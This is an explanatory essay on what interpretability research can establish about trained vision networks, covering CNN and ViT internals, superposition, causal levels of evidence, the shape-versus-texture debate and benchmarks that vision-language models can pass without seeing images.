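# What interpretability can establish about trained vision networks

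## Vision networks and the claims made about them

A vision network is a computer program that takes an image as a grid of numbers and returns an output about it, most often a label such as "golden retriever". Its designers choose the architecture (the order of the arithmetic) but don't write the rules for getting from image to output. Those rules depend on millions of numbers called weights. A training procedure starts the weights at random values and adjusts them step by step to reduce the errors on a collection of labelled images. The usual collection is ImageNet, whose standard version has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, roughly a hundred of them dog breeds.

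Interpretability is the study of what a trained network has learned to do and how it does it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that researchers know every weight, can compute every intermediate number exactly and can change any of them, but still don't understand the system. They lack a higher-level description, in terms like "curve", "fur" or "dog head", and much of the argument in the field is about what evidence would justify one.

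### From pixels to a label

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides filters, which are small blocks of weights (5 by 5, for example), over an image. At each position, the network multiplies the numbers under the filter by the corresponding weights, adds up the products and a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. This last step is called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). The results form a grid whose values are high where the image matches the filter. Each layer applies many filters, producing a stack of grids called channels, and the next layer applies its own filters to that stack. A unit is one neuron or one channel in a layer, and its activation is its value for a given image. For a channel, researchers often use the largest or average value over all positions.

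Later layers respond to more complicated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes how lines combine into curves in InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and how eyes, snouts and fur combine into dog heads in later layers. In simple cases, the weights show this. The 5-by-5 block of weights connecting an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation has positive weights along an arc and small negative or near-zero weights around it. Finally, the network condenses the last stack into a list of numbers, computes each class's score as a weighted sum of that list, and outputs the class with the highest score.

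A vision transformer (ViT) first divides an image into square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the patches are typically 16 pixels on a side, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 of them. A learned matrix turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the paper's smallest model. The network adds a learned code for the patch's position and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence. The class token gathers information about the whole image and doesn't correspond to any patch.

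The vectors then pass through a series of blocks, 12 in the smallest model. Each block begins with attention: the network compares every vector with all the others, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and uses them to form a weighted average of information from across the image. A small two-layer network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), then processes each vector on its own. The results add to the vector and do not replace it:

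z′ = attention(norm(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(norm(z′)) + z′

Here z is the vector entering the block, and "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size. After the last block, a classifier computes the label from the class token alone.

The running sum is called the residual stream. The term comes from work on language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A ViT adds its layers' outputs in the same way, and each patch has its own stream.

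A CNN applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it relates nearby pixels from the start and responds to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. A ViT has to learn from data even which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet alone were a few percentage points less accurate than CNNs of similar size, but matched or beat them after training on 14 to 300 million images. Similar accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a CNN and a ViT reach their labels in similar ways.

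### Units, features and superposition

The obvious way to study a network is one unit at a time, and this works for some units. InceptionV1 has units that respond to curves of one orientation and to very little else. Another unit responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues looked for something these have in common and found nothing. They call such units polysemantic.

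For this reason they define a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, meaning a weighted sum over units that tracks one visual property. A single unit is the simplest case. There is some reason to expect single units to matter in a CNN, because the ReLU acts on each one separately. This reasoning doesn't apply to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get exactly the same behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special status. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, by Kim, Kim and colleagues, human raters found directions extracted by a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features) easier to interpret than the units of a ViT.

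A layer can also hold more features than it has units, which is called superposition. Olah and colleagues traced a fairly clean car detector in InceptionV1 and found that the next layer spread its signal over several units that mostly respond to dogs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) later produced the effect deliberately in small networks with artificial data. Superposition works because most features are absent from most images. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a minimal case in which two features, each 0 or 1, are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. If h is 1, only the first feature is present; if it is −1, only the second is. The code fails when both are present and cancel. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this happens with probability p², or once in 10,000 images when p is 0.01. Recovering the values requires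 a nonlinear step such as a ReLU. The best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, so a linear test can score badly on a feature that the layer does encode. Units that respond to more than one feature do not prove superposition, because two features at right angles to each other, which do not overlap, will also produce such units if they lie at 45 degrees to the unit axes.

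### Six kinds of claim

Someone who says "this network recognises dogs by their fur" may mean any of the following, listed from weakest claim to strongest.

1. The network behaves in a certain way on certain images. Blur the fur in a set of dog photographs, and the network assigns fewer of them to dog classes.
2. Information is present inside. From the activations of some layer, a simple classifier can tell furry things from smooth ones.
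3. The network uses that information. Erase it from the layer, and the dog scores fall.
4. A part plays a stated role. This channel detects fur, and it raises the dog scores when fur is there.
5. The parts have a stated organisation. Fur detectors feed dog-head detectors, which combine fur with eyes and snout and then feed the dog classes.
6. The same holds elsewhere: after training from another random start, in a ViT, on sketches, in people.

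The order is only rough. A purely behavioural finding can hold for a hundred networks without anyone having looked inside one, and the long dispute over whether CNNs rely on texture or shape began with behavioural findings. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a single feature on their own six-level scale, and they likewise warn against assuming that each level implies the one below.

Problems usually start when people treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the inferential steps between the two. It covers neural networks in general, with only a short passage on vision, and draws heavily on neuroscience, which faced most of these problems earlier.

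One of these steps is inferring that a network uses information because the information is present. A layer that carries enough detail to separate a hundred breeds of dog will probably carry information about fur, whether or not anything later depends on it. Hu and colleagues note that experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only part of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. To test whether a network uses the information, researchers can remove or alter it and check whether the later stages change as expected.

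Suppose researchers silence a channel and the network's dog scores fall. The channel affects those scores, but its function is still unknown. It might detect fur, or it might detect dog bodies, which nearly always come with fur. Olah and colleagues give fur-texture and dog-body detectors as an example of two things that are highly correlated but importantly different. The scores might also have fallen because later layers received activations unlike any they had in training. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in zebra finches. Briefly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once because it upsets circuits downstream, yet birds that lose the region permanently recover. They advise stating the supposed operation and deriving predictions from it, including predictions of no effect. If the channel detects fur, silencing it should also reduce accuracy on bears and Persian cats, but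 should hardly affect accuracy on the Mexican hairless, a dog breed with its own ImageNet class.

Knowing what each part of a network detects does not establish how the parts are connected. According to Olah and colleagues, InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other and merge some layers later. It could instead have used a detector for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. Both designs contain a fur detector, and they might label almost every photograph the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that also matches its intermediate steps. Telling the designs apart requires an intervention that would affect them differently. If the pathways inhibit each other, silencing the left-facing one should increase activity in the right-facing one. Hu and colleagues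 use an example from the mouse motor cortex, where activity recovered quickly after experimenters silenced one hemisphere but did not recover when they silenced both. This suggested that the two hemispheres were partly redundant and that either could restore activity in the other.

Whether a finding holds for other networks depends on how it is worded. For example, "fur matters for dogs" might be true of every network trained on ImageNet, while "this channel carries fur" is true of only one. Hu and colleagues cite language-model studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components that implemented it changed. They treat the choice of object (unit, direction, circuit, whole population) as a hypothesis because a method that looks for units will tend to find units. They also want researchers to count the measuring method as part of the evidence.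 These principles are sensible, but they are based on lessons from past mistakes and parallels with neuroscience. Hu and colleagues do not test whether studies that follow the principles reach conclusions that last longer.

### Observing, intervening and asking what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, which Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply to interpretability in *Position*. They discuss language models, but the levels do not depend on whether a network processes text or images.

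The lowest level is association. Observation is enough to answer questions at this level, such as whether the label is more often a dog when the fur channel is active. The next level is intervention, which asks how the dog scores change, on average over a set of images, if an experimenter sets the channel to zero. The highest level is the counterfactual, which concerns one case that has already happened. If the network labelled a photograph a spaniel, for example, would it have done so had the fur channel been inactive? Evidence from one level does not by itself settle a question from the level above. The fur channel and the dog score could rise together because some earlier layer drives both, and no amount of observation can rule that out.

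The levels are a separate classification from the six claims. Blurring the fur in a photograph is also an intervention, but on the image, and it can show that fur affects the label without showing anything about what happens inside the network. A probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) gives evidence about the inside of the network, but that evidence is only observational.

Evidence from the right level can still fit several answers equally well. Joshi and colleagues call the question of whether it singles out one answer identifiability. If replacing the activations of some group of units changes the label from "dog" to "cat", that group is enough to change the label, but another group might be too. The experiment therefore supports calling the group "a circuit for dogs", but further work would have to rule out other groups before it could be called "the circuit for dogs".

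Joshi and colleagues' treatment of counterfactuals is more debatable. On the standard account, answering a counterfactual question takes three steps: infer the background conditions that produced the observed case, make the change, and recompute the outcome with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues hold that activation patching (replacing a part's activation with the one it had on a different input) performs only the second step. This looks too strict for an ordinary image classifier. Such a network is deterministic and its only background conditions are the image and the weights, so rerunning it on the same spaniel photograph with one activation changed gives exactly the output it would have produced. Joshi and colleagues themselves list as an open question when patching and true counterfactuals coincide in transformers. The real difficulty is specifying the change when the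 question is about fur rather than a number. "If this spaniel had had no fur" doesn't specify how its outline or the shading on its flank would change, and "if the fur channel had been silent" could mean that the channel is set to zero, to its average, or to its value on a photograph of a frog.

Joshi and colleagues also checked how closely published wording follows the evidence. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, 53.5 per cent used language that a reader could take as stronger than the method supports, typically by reporting an intervention in counterfactual terms. This figure is uncertain because language models did the coding, with only moderate agreement among them, and treating conventional phrases more leniently lowers it to 47 per cent. The codebook also classed "encodes" as counterfactual, although many researchers use the word to mean only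 that a probe can recover the property. The study therefore measures how easily readers could overinterpret a claim, and does not establish how many of the findings are wrong.

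## Behavioural tests: do networks recognise objects by shape or by texture?

In a behavioural test, researchers change the images they give a network and record how its labels change. Since 2018, they have used such tests to ask whether CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects by shape or by texture. The answer has varied with the test: texture in 2018, local shape in 2025, and texture again in July 2026.

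The question has several meanings. It may be about preference, meaning which class the network chooses when an image combines the shape of a cat with the texture of an elephant. It may be about reliance, meaning how much accuracy on ordinary photographs falls when researchers weaken one cue. Or it may be about encoding, meaning whether the network's activations carry information about shape or texture. These can have different answers. For example, a network could recognise most photographs by shape and still classify the cat-elephant image as an elephant, because elephant skin covers the whole picture and the cat's outline takes up little of it.

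### Images with conflicting cues

Researchers used to think that CNNs usually assemble edges into parts and parts into whole object shapes. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared this account with the possibility that CNNs rely mostly on local texture. They first tested silhouettes and edge drawings, and CNNs did much worse than people. But CNNs tend to fail on any image that looks unlike their training photographs, so this result might have had little to do with shape. They needed images that looked natural but still separated shape from texture.

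The study used 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 categories such as cat, bottle and airplane, and 48 texture images, three per category. Animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Textures for manufactured objects were often pictures filled with copies of the object, such as many bottles side by side. All four CNNs tested classified all these source images correctly. A style-transfer algorithm then altered each photograph so that its local patterns matched those of a texture image while its main contours stayed in place. This produced 1,280 images, of which 80 were excluded from the analysis because their photograph and texture came from the same category.

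Ten people labelled the images too. They saw each one for a fifth of a second, then a noise pattern meant to cut short any further visual processing, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = correct shape answers / (correct shape answers + correct texture answers)

People scored 95.9 per cent. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer CNN, scored 22.1 per cent, and the other three CNNs scored between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. The people had received neutral instructions. A separate group told to ignore shape and pick the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

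Geirhos and colleagues then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer predicted the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81 per cent. Since the architecture was the same, convolution alone cannot make a network prefer texture. On ordinary photographs, the new network's accuracy was 60.2 per cent, against 76.1 per cent for the standard one, but training on both sets of images recovered nearly all of the loss.

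### What the training recipe changes

Much milder changes than training on stylised paintings also increase a network's shape bias. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, started with random cropping, a routine part of training. At each training step, the program cuts out a random rectangle covering 8 to 100 per cent of the photograph and stretches it to full size. A small crop of a dog may contain plenty of fur and no outline. Replacing random crops with central ones raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent.

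They then kept random crops and added other changes one at a time, keeping each as they added the next. Distorting the colours of half the training images brought the score to 25.8 per cent, adding blur raised it to 30.7, and adding noise raised it to 36.1. Requiring each crop to cover at least 64 per cent of the photograph raised it to 48.7, and stronger distortion with longer training raised it to 62.2. Over the same series of changes, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6 to 71.1 per cent. Architecture mattered much less. A ResNet-50 with attention in place of its convolutions scored 20.2 per cent, against 23.2 for the matching CNN.

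CNNs can also learn shape without difficulty. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Navon figures, which are large letters made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter serves as the shape and the small one as the texture, so classifying by shape and classifying by texture differ only in scale. The networks learned to classify the large letter at least as accurately as the small one. The preference for texture therefore seems to come mostly from ImageNet and from how the training recipe alters its images.

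Later work has raised shape bias further. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes training on images whose sharpness, contrast and colour change as an infant's eyesight does. Shape bias rose from 0.34 to 0.85. Models trained with the contrast changes reached 0.73, while those trained with only the sharpness changes reached 0.41. This gap is surprising given how much earlier work had concentrated on blur.

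These findings are all about preference. They support a statement such as "a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with the standard recipe usually picks the texture class on these hybrids", and they count against generalising it to all CNNs.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The cue-conflict test is still used. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), for instance, applies a version of it to small images and reports that training with language leads networks to rely less on texture and more on shape. But the test's pictures and its score both have problems.

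Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the texture half of each hybrid also contains colour and pieces of contour. For example, a network that answers "clock" for an airplane covered in clocks may have recognised a small clock by its shape. Style transfer also applies the texture to the background, so the texture class covers a larger area than the shape class. Human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

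One control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues bears on the second objection. They pasted textures inside object silhouettes and left the background white, and the CNNs' texture bias weakened. They considered these images harder to interpret because the cues are less clearly separated, but the result is what one would expect if the painted background had been contributing to the bias.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured the leakage between cues. They compared how well a range of networks recognised each class in the hybrids with how well they recognised it in silhouettes and in edge drawings. If the shape half of a hybrid carried the whole shape, success on that half should correlate with success on both silhouettes and edge drawings. It correlated mainly with success on edge drawings and not with success on silhouettes. Success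 on the texture half also correlated with the shape measures, though it should not have.

They also asked 22 people to name both classes in each hybrid. People got the shape right 78 per cent of the time and the texture 42 per cent. Agreement among them, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. So people may choose shape in this test partly because they often can't tell what the texture is. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

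Another weakness of the score is that it is a ratio that leaves out images on which the network's answer matches neither cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of two networks shown the same hybrids. The first names the shape class on 8 per cent of them and the texture class on 2 per cent, so its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8. The second names the shape class on 80 per cent and the texture class on 20 per cent, so its shape bias is also 80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8. The scores are equal even though the second network recognises one of the two cues in every image and the first matches neither on 90 per cent of them.

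Real networks show the same effect. Hermann and colleagues report the two parts of the ratio separately. For their standard ResNet-50, 11.7 per cent of answers match the shape class and 48.4 per cent match the texture class, so about 40 per cent match neither. They also tested a ResNet-50 trained mainly to tell how far a picture had been rotated. Its shape bias was higher than that of a comparable network trained on class labels (32.3 per cent against 21.9), mostly because it gave fewer correct texture answers (29.8 per cent against 48.2). Its share of correct shape answers was only slightly higher (14.2 per cent against 13.5).

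Measured shape bias also depends on which answers the scoring allows. The usual scoring keeps only the ImageNet classes that belong to the 16 categories. If a network's top three answers are rabbit, cat and dog, and rabbit is not on the list, its answer counts as "cat". Kim and colleagues found that ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape class on 20 per cent of hybrids and the texture class on 30 per cent under this rule, but on 4 and 21 per cent when all classes could compete. Shape bias computed from these averages is 40 per cent under the restricted rule and 16 per cent with all classes allowed. The standard scoring therefore made the CNNs look less texture-biased than their unrestricted answers did.

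Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images from 20 classes. Ten classes have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and appear as white contours on black. The other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry, and appear as rearranged patches cut from inside the object. Each image is scored by the rank r of the correct class among all the network's answers:

sensitivity = average of 1/r over the images

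The network scores 1 if it ranks the correct answer first, 0.5 if second and 0.01 if hundredth. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of shape and texture sensitivity. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49, close to an even balance, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

Reporting the two sensitivities separately is a clear improvement. The figure of 0.49 is harder to use, because no image in the set has a shape and texture that conflict. It compares how well a network recognises line drawings of hourglasses with how well it recognises scrambled pieces of strawberry, and a different choice of classes could raise or lower it. Kim and colleagues found that adding less distinctive classes made the results mixed and statistically insignificant. Their test measures how far each cue suffices by itself for classes chosen to suit it, not which cue a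 network prefers when the two conflict or how much it relies on each in ordinary photographs.

### Weakening one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues gave up hybrids and damaged ordinary photographs. They used six operators, two for each cue.

- For shape, patch shuffle cuts the picture into square tiles and rearranges them, and patch rotation turns each tile where it stands.
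- For texture, a bilateral filter smooths surfaces but largely keeps strong edges, and Gaussian blur smooths everything.
- For colour, one operator converts the picture to greyscale and the other swaps its red, green and blue channels.

Twenty people took part in the comparison with networks, which used patch shuffle, the bilateral filter and greyscale. The 800 photographs covered 16 categories, and most were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence. Each person saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds, then chose from a grid of written category names or pressed "not clear" if they could not tell. The table gives accuracy on the damaged pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the undamaged ones.

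| | Shuffled, 3×3 tiles | Shuffled, 6×6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| ViT trained on images with captions (CLIP) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

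The standard ResNet-50 keeps 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter smooths the texture, but 28 per cent when the 6-by-6 shuffle breaks up what Burgert and colleagues call local shape. They conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. In a further test on all of ImageNet, 88 per cent of classes lost more accuracy from the shuffle than from the filter. The exceptions included zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall.

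This contradicts the 2018 study less than the two titles suggest. The pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the tiles measure about 75 pixels in the 3-by-3 shuffle and 37 in the 6-by-6. When large tiles are shuffled, destroying the overall arrangement, the standard network loses only 17 per cent of its accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local texture with global shape, and both studies find that global shape matters little to an ordinary ImageNet CNN. They disagree about what to call the local patterns it does use. A dog's eye and nose fit inside a large tile, but small tiles may cut them apart. Whether such a pattern is a small shape or a coarse texture is partly a matter of definition.

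Some of the gap between people and networks comes from the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category more than half of its total probability, a condition that did not apply to people. Counting the top answer instead raises the ResNet-50's score from 28 to 36 per cent under the 6-by-6 shuffle and from 80 to 84 per cent under the filter, but leaves the order of the cues unchanged.

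Shuffling also adds a grid of false edges to the picture. To check their effect, Burgert and colleagues laid the seams from a shuffled picture over the intact one. With an 8-by-8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 fell to 54 per cent with the seams alone and to 7 with the full shuffle. The seams also interrupt real contours, so some of the 46 points lost may come from damage to shape. Even so, false edges may account for a good part of this network's loss under shuffling. ConvNeXtV2 fell to 91 per cent with the seams alone and to 35 with the full shuffle, so most of its loss comes from the rearrangement.

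Differences between rows of the table may not reflect differences in reliance on local shape. People keep far more accuracy under the shuffle than the standard ResNet-50 does, which could mean that they depend less on local shape or that they are better at recognising an object from pieces. Modern training raised the ResNet-50 from 28 to 62 per cent, and that could also reflect either weaker dependence on local shape or more skill with damaged pictures. Kim and colleagues met a similar problem when they turned the suppression method into a preference score, because networks trained with augmentations designed to promote shape were scored as preferring texture.

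### Medical and satellite images

Blurring and shuffling can be applied to any image, including those without the recognisable object outlines that style transfer needs. This let Burgert and colleagues compare ResNet-50s trained on five medical and five satellite datasets with networks for everyday photographs. Because the datasets have different numbers of classes, they rescaled accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is accuracy on the unaltered images.

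Shuffling did the most harm to networks for everyday photographs, while removing texture or colour had little effect. Most of the medical networks depended heavily on colour, which fits tasks such as reading stained tissue or photographs of skin. The exception was networks for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Smoothing the texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells and little effect on images of skin and retinas. The satellite networks lost a great deal of accuracy without texture and a notable amount without colour, but shuffling harmed them less than it harmed networks for everyday photographs. This makes sense because a field or a housing estate is a repeating pattern with no outline of its own.

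These comparisons apply the same operator to different datasets, so they do not require judging whether a shuffle is more severe than a filter. The same filter setting may still remove most of the information that identifies a ploughed field and almost none of the information that identifies a teapot. But that difference is part of the answer if the question is which information a network needs to classify satellite images. The results are good evidence that the features a network relies on depend on its task, so conclusions drawn from ImageNet should not be assumed to hold for medical images.

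### Matching the damage

Comparing 80 with 28 per cent assumes that the filter and the shuffle are equally severe, but Burgert and colleagues' own measurements give reason to doubt this. At a representative setting, the bilateral filter left 52 per cent of the original score on their texture measures, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left 18 per cent on their shape measures. These measures do not share a scale, so we can't tell exactly how unequal the two are, but nothing shows them to be equal. People lost 24 per cent of their accuracy to the shuffle and 2 per cent to the filter, which could mean either that the shuffle destroys more information or that people rely more on shape.

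Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, propose a common scale, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI). It estimates, without using any of the networks under test, how much harder an operator makes it to tell the categories apart.

1. Describe every photograph by a fixed set of handcrafted features. These are wavelet coefficients, which record how strongly fine and coarse patterns appear in each of 21 regions of the picture.
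2. Using undamaged photographs only, compress these descriptions to at most 512 numbers each, then find the directions (at most 15 for 16 categories) that best separate the categories.
3. Place the damaged photographs in the same space and compute the separability J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them.

In symbols, with zᵢ for the position of photograph i, μₖ for the average position of the nₖ photographs in category k, and μ for the average of all photographs:

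J = Σₖ nₖ‖μₖ − μ‖² / Σₖ Σᵢ∈ₖ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖²

SDI = 1 − J_damaged / J_clean

An SDI of 0 means that the categories are as easy to separate as before. If J were 4 for the clean photographs and 3 for blurred ones, the SDI would be 0.25. Suppose a blur and a distortion both have an SDI of 0.25, and a network keeps 70 per cent of its accuracy under the blur and 80 per cent under the distortion. If the index is sound, the two removed equal amounts of information about the category, so the network must have lost more accuracy under the blur because it depends more on what the blur removes than on what the distortion removes.

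Jiang and colleagues ran this comparison for Gaussian blur and for grid distortion, which warps the image. They varied the strength of each and compared results where the two ranges of SDI overlapped. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy under blur than under distortion. They conclude that these CNNs rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the 2025 conclusion.

The stated reason for the reversal is that unmatched tests overstate reliance on shape, because a shuffle that removes most of the information about the category will sharply reduce any network's accuracy. This is reasonable, but the paper's own figures suggest that matching explains only part of the reversal. At one representative setting of each operator, before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64.1 per cent of its accuracy under blur and 72.3 per cent under distortion. Blur also did more harm than distortion to ConvNeXt,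 InceptionV3 and MobileNetV4. Only EfficientNet kept more of its accuracy under blur (75.5 per cent) than under distortion (72.7 per cent). For four of the five CNNs, then, the 2025 finding already did not hold before the index was applied.

Jiang and colleagues used different operators, replacing the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and the shuffle with grid distortion. The second replacement probably matters more, because Burgert and colleagues had also tried Gaussian blur, together with patch rotation, and got much the same results as with their main operators. On measures of edge structure, grid distortion is about as destructive as the 6-by-6 shuffle. Yet a ResNet-50 kept 72 per cent of its accuracy under grid distortion and 28 per cent under the shuffle (the two studies scored answers differently, so the gap is only approximate). Grid distortion moves a contour from its old position,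 which is what the edge measures detect, but leaves it in one piece, whereas shuffling cuts it up. A network that recognises objects from short stretches of contour could therefore cope with grid distortion and fail on shuffled images, in which case both studies would be right about the operators they used.

Gaussian blur does not affect texture alone either. One of the edge measures, the correlation between brightness gradients before and after filtering, was 0.57 for blur and 0.86 for the bilateral filter. Some of the accuracy lost to blur may therefore come from a loss of shape. The index combines all the damage an operator does to the categories and cannot separate it by cue.

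The index also depends on its handcrafted features. If wavelet coefficients miss information that networks use, two operators with the same SDI can still differ in severity. The coefficients record where in a region a pattern lies, so bending a picture changes them even when any viewer would still recognise the object. If this inflates the SDI of grid distortion, matching operators by SDI pairs a mild distortion with a more severe blur and makes texture look more important than it is. Jiang and colleagues similarly criticise the older edge measures, which fall sharply when a picture shifts by five pixels.

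Another difficulty is that the same clean photographs are used both to choose the separating directions and to set the baseline. With 800 photographs and up to 512 numbers for each, the procedure can find directions that separate these photographs partly by chance. Almost any change to them would then lower J, whether or not it removed information about the categories. Holding out some clean photographs for the baseline would show how large this effect is. Jiang and colleagues report broadly similar trends with three other measures of separation, which is reassuring about the formula but is weaker evidence about the features. They state that their conclusions are conditional on the operators, models, dataset and feature space.

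Their study, like Burgert and colleagues', is evidence about which cues a network relies on. Its best-supported point is the objection that a raw loss of accuracy reflects both how much the network depends on a cue and how severe the operator is. Together, the two studies show that blurring images or cutting contours apart lowers an ordinary ImageNet CNN's accuracy much more than removing colour does. Neither study ranks shape and texture in a way that holds for every reasonable method of removing them.

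### Whether the network encodes shape at all

Behavioural tests can't settle what a network encodes, so Hermann and colleagues trained probes on the activations that cue-conflict images produced in two texture-preferring CNNs. One probe predicted the shape class and another the texture class, each from 16 options, so chance accuracy was about 6 per cent. At AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the shape probe was right 77.9 per cent of the time and the texture probe 65.6 per cent. Near the end of ResNet-50, the shape probe was right 66.2 per cent of the time and the texture probe 80.9 per cent. Shape became harder to decode in the layers after that. Although these networks choose the texture class, their activations contain a good deal of information about shape.

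In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of a network's dimensions encode shape and how many encode texture. They made pairs of images with the same object silhouette in different textures, and pairs with the same texture on different objects. If a dimension's activations are correlated across pairs that share a silhouette, it presumably carries information about silhouettes. Of the 2,048 dimensions in ResNet-50's final stage, they estimated from these correlations that 349 encode shape and 692 encode texture, and assigned the rest to neither. When the network was trained on the repainted ImageNet, the estimates were 536 for shape and 477 for texture.

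The difference between the two networks is more informative than the absolute numbers. The same method assigned 276 shape dimensions to a BagNet, a CNN whose local features each depend on at most 9 by 9 pixels and so can't capture an extended outline. Most of the 349 may therefore reflect short pieces of edge, or the way the method divides up the total. Islam and colleagues also trained a small network to draw the object's silhouette from the activations. In one example, a CNN trained on repainted images correctly classified a bird, but only part of the bird's silhouette could be recovered, so a high shape bias does not guarantee that a network represents the whole shape.

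Recent ViTs seem to hold more information about shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tests 25 of them with linear probes trained on natural photographs to distinguish patches on the main object from patches of background. The probes were then tested on the same scenes with random textures or plain colours filling the object and its surroundings. A probe that relied on texture would have failed, but the majority kept most of their accuracy and some lost none. Probes on untrained networks did poorly even on the original photographs. On artificial images, the probes tended to pick out enclosed or convex regions, as people do, but showed no clear preference for symmetrical ones.

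Separating an object from its background is a different task from naming it, and the probes do not show that any ViT uses this information to choose a label. The models trained to classify ImageNet objects, which are the most similar to the CNNs in the dispute, generally lost the most accuracy when the textures changed, with the exception of DeiT III.

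## Behavioural tests: what success and failure show about visual ability

Researchers also use behavioural tests to decide whether a network can see something at all, such as a fracture in an X-ray or the number of mugs on a table. A score supports a conclusion only if it results from the network having or lacking that ability. In many tests, a network could score well without the ability, and the design of the test could also make a network that has the ability score badly.

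### Right answers by another route

In shortcut learning, a network learns a rule that works on its training images and on test images from the same source, but is not the rule its designers wanted. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a network could label many cow photographs correctly by recognising grass. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) attribute many failures of neural networks to this problem. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites earlier work in which classifiers gave the same object different labels in different surroundings.

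Developers use ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays, to test vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that cannot process images on the public questions, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. The wording of the questions and answers must have contained many clues to the correct choices. So a high score on this test doesn't by itself show that a model can read an X-ray, although models that did receive the X-rays may still have used them.

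### Taking the image away

An obvious way to check whether models need the images is to ask the same questions without them. Asadi and colleagues did this with four leading models on six widely used tests. On average, the models' accuracy without images was 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy with them.

That ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test about microscope images, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly without the images and 61.5 per cent with them, a ratio of 0.71. Guessing among five options would give 20 per cent. Subtracting that from both figures lowers the ratio to 0.57, which is still high for a test of vision.

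A model's accuracy without the image also depends on how the experimenter withholds it. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it was less accurate than when they left the image out without comment. Test designers often use the explicit instruction to guess to find questions that don't need the image, so they probably miss some. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works in two different modes, but they did not examine its internals, and the cause of the difference remains unclear.

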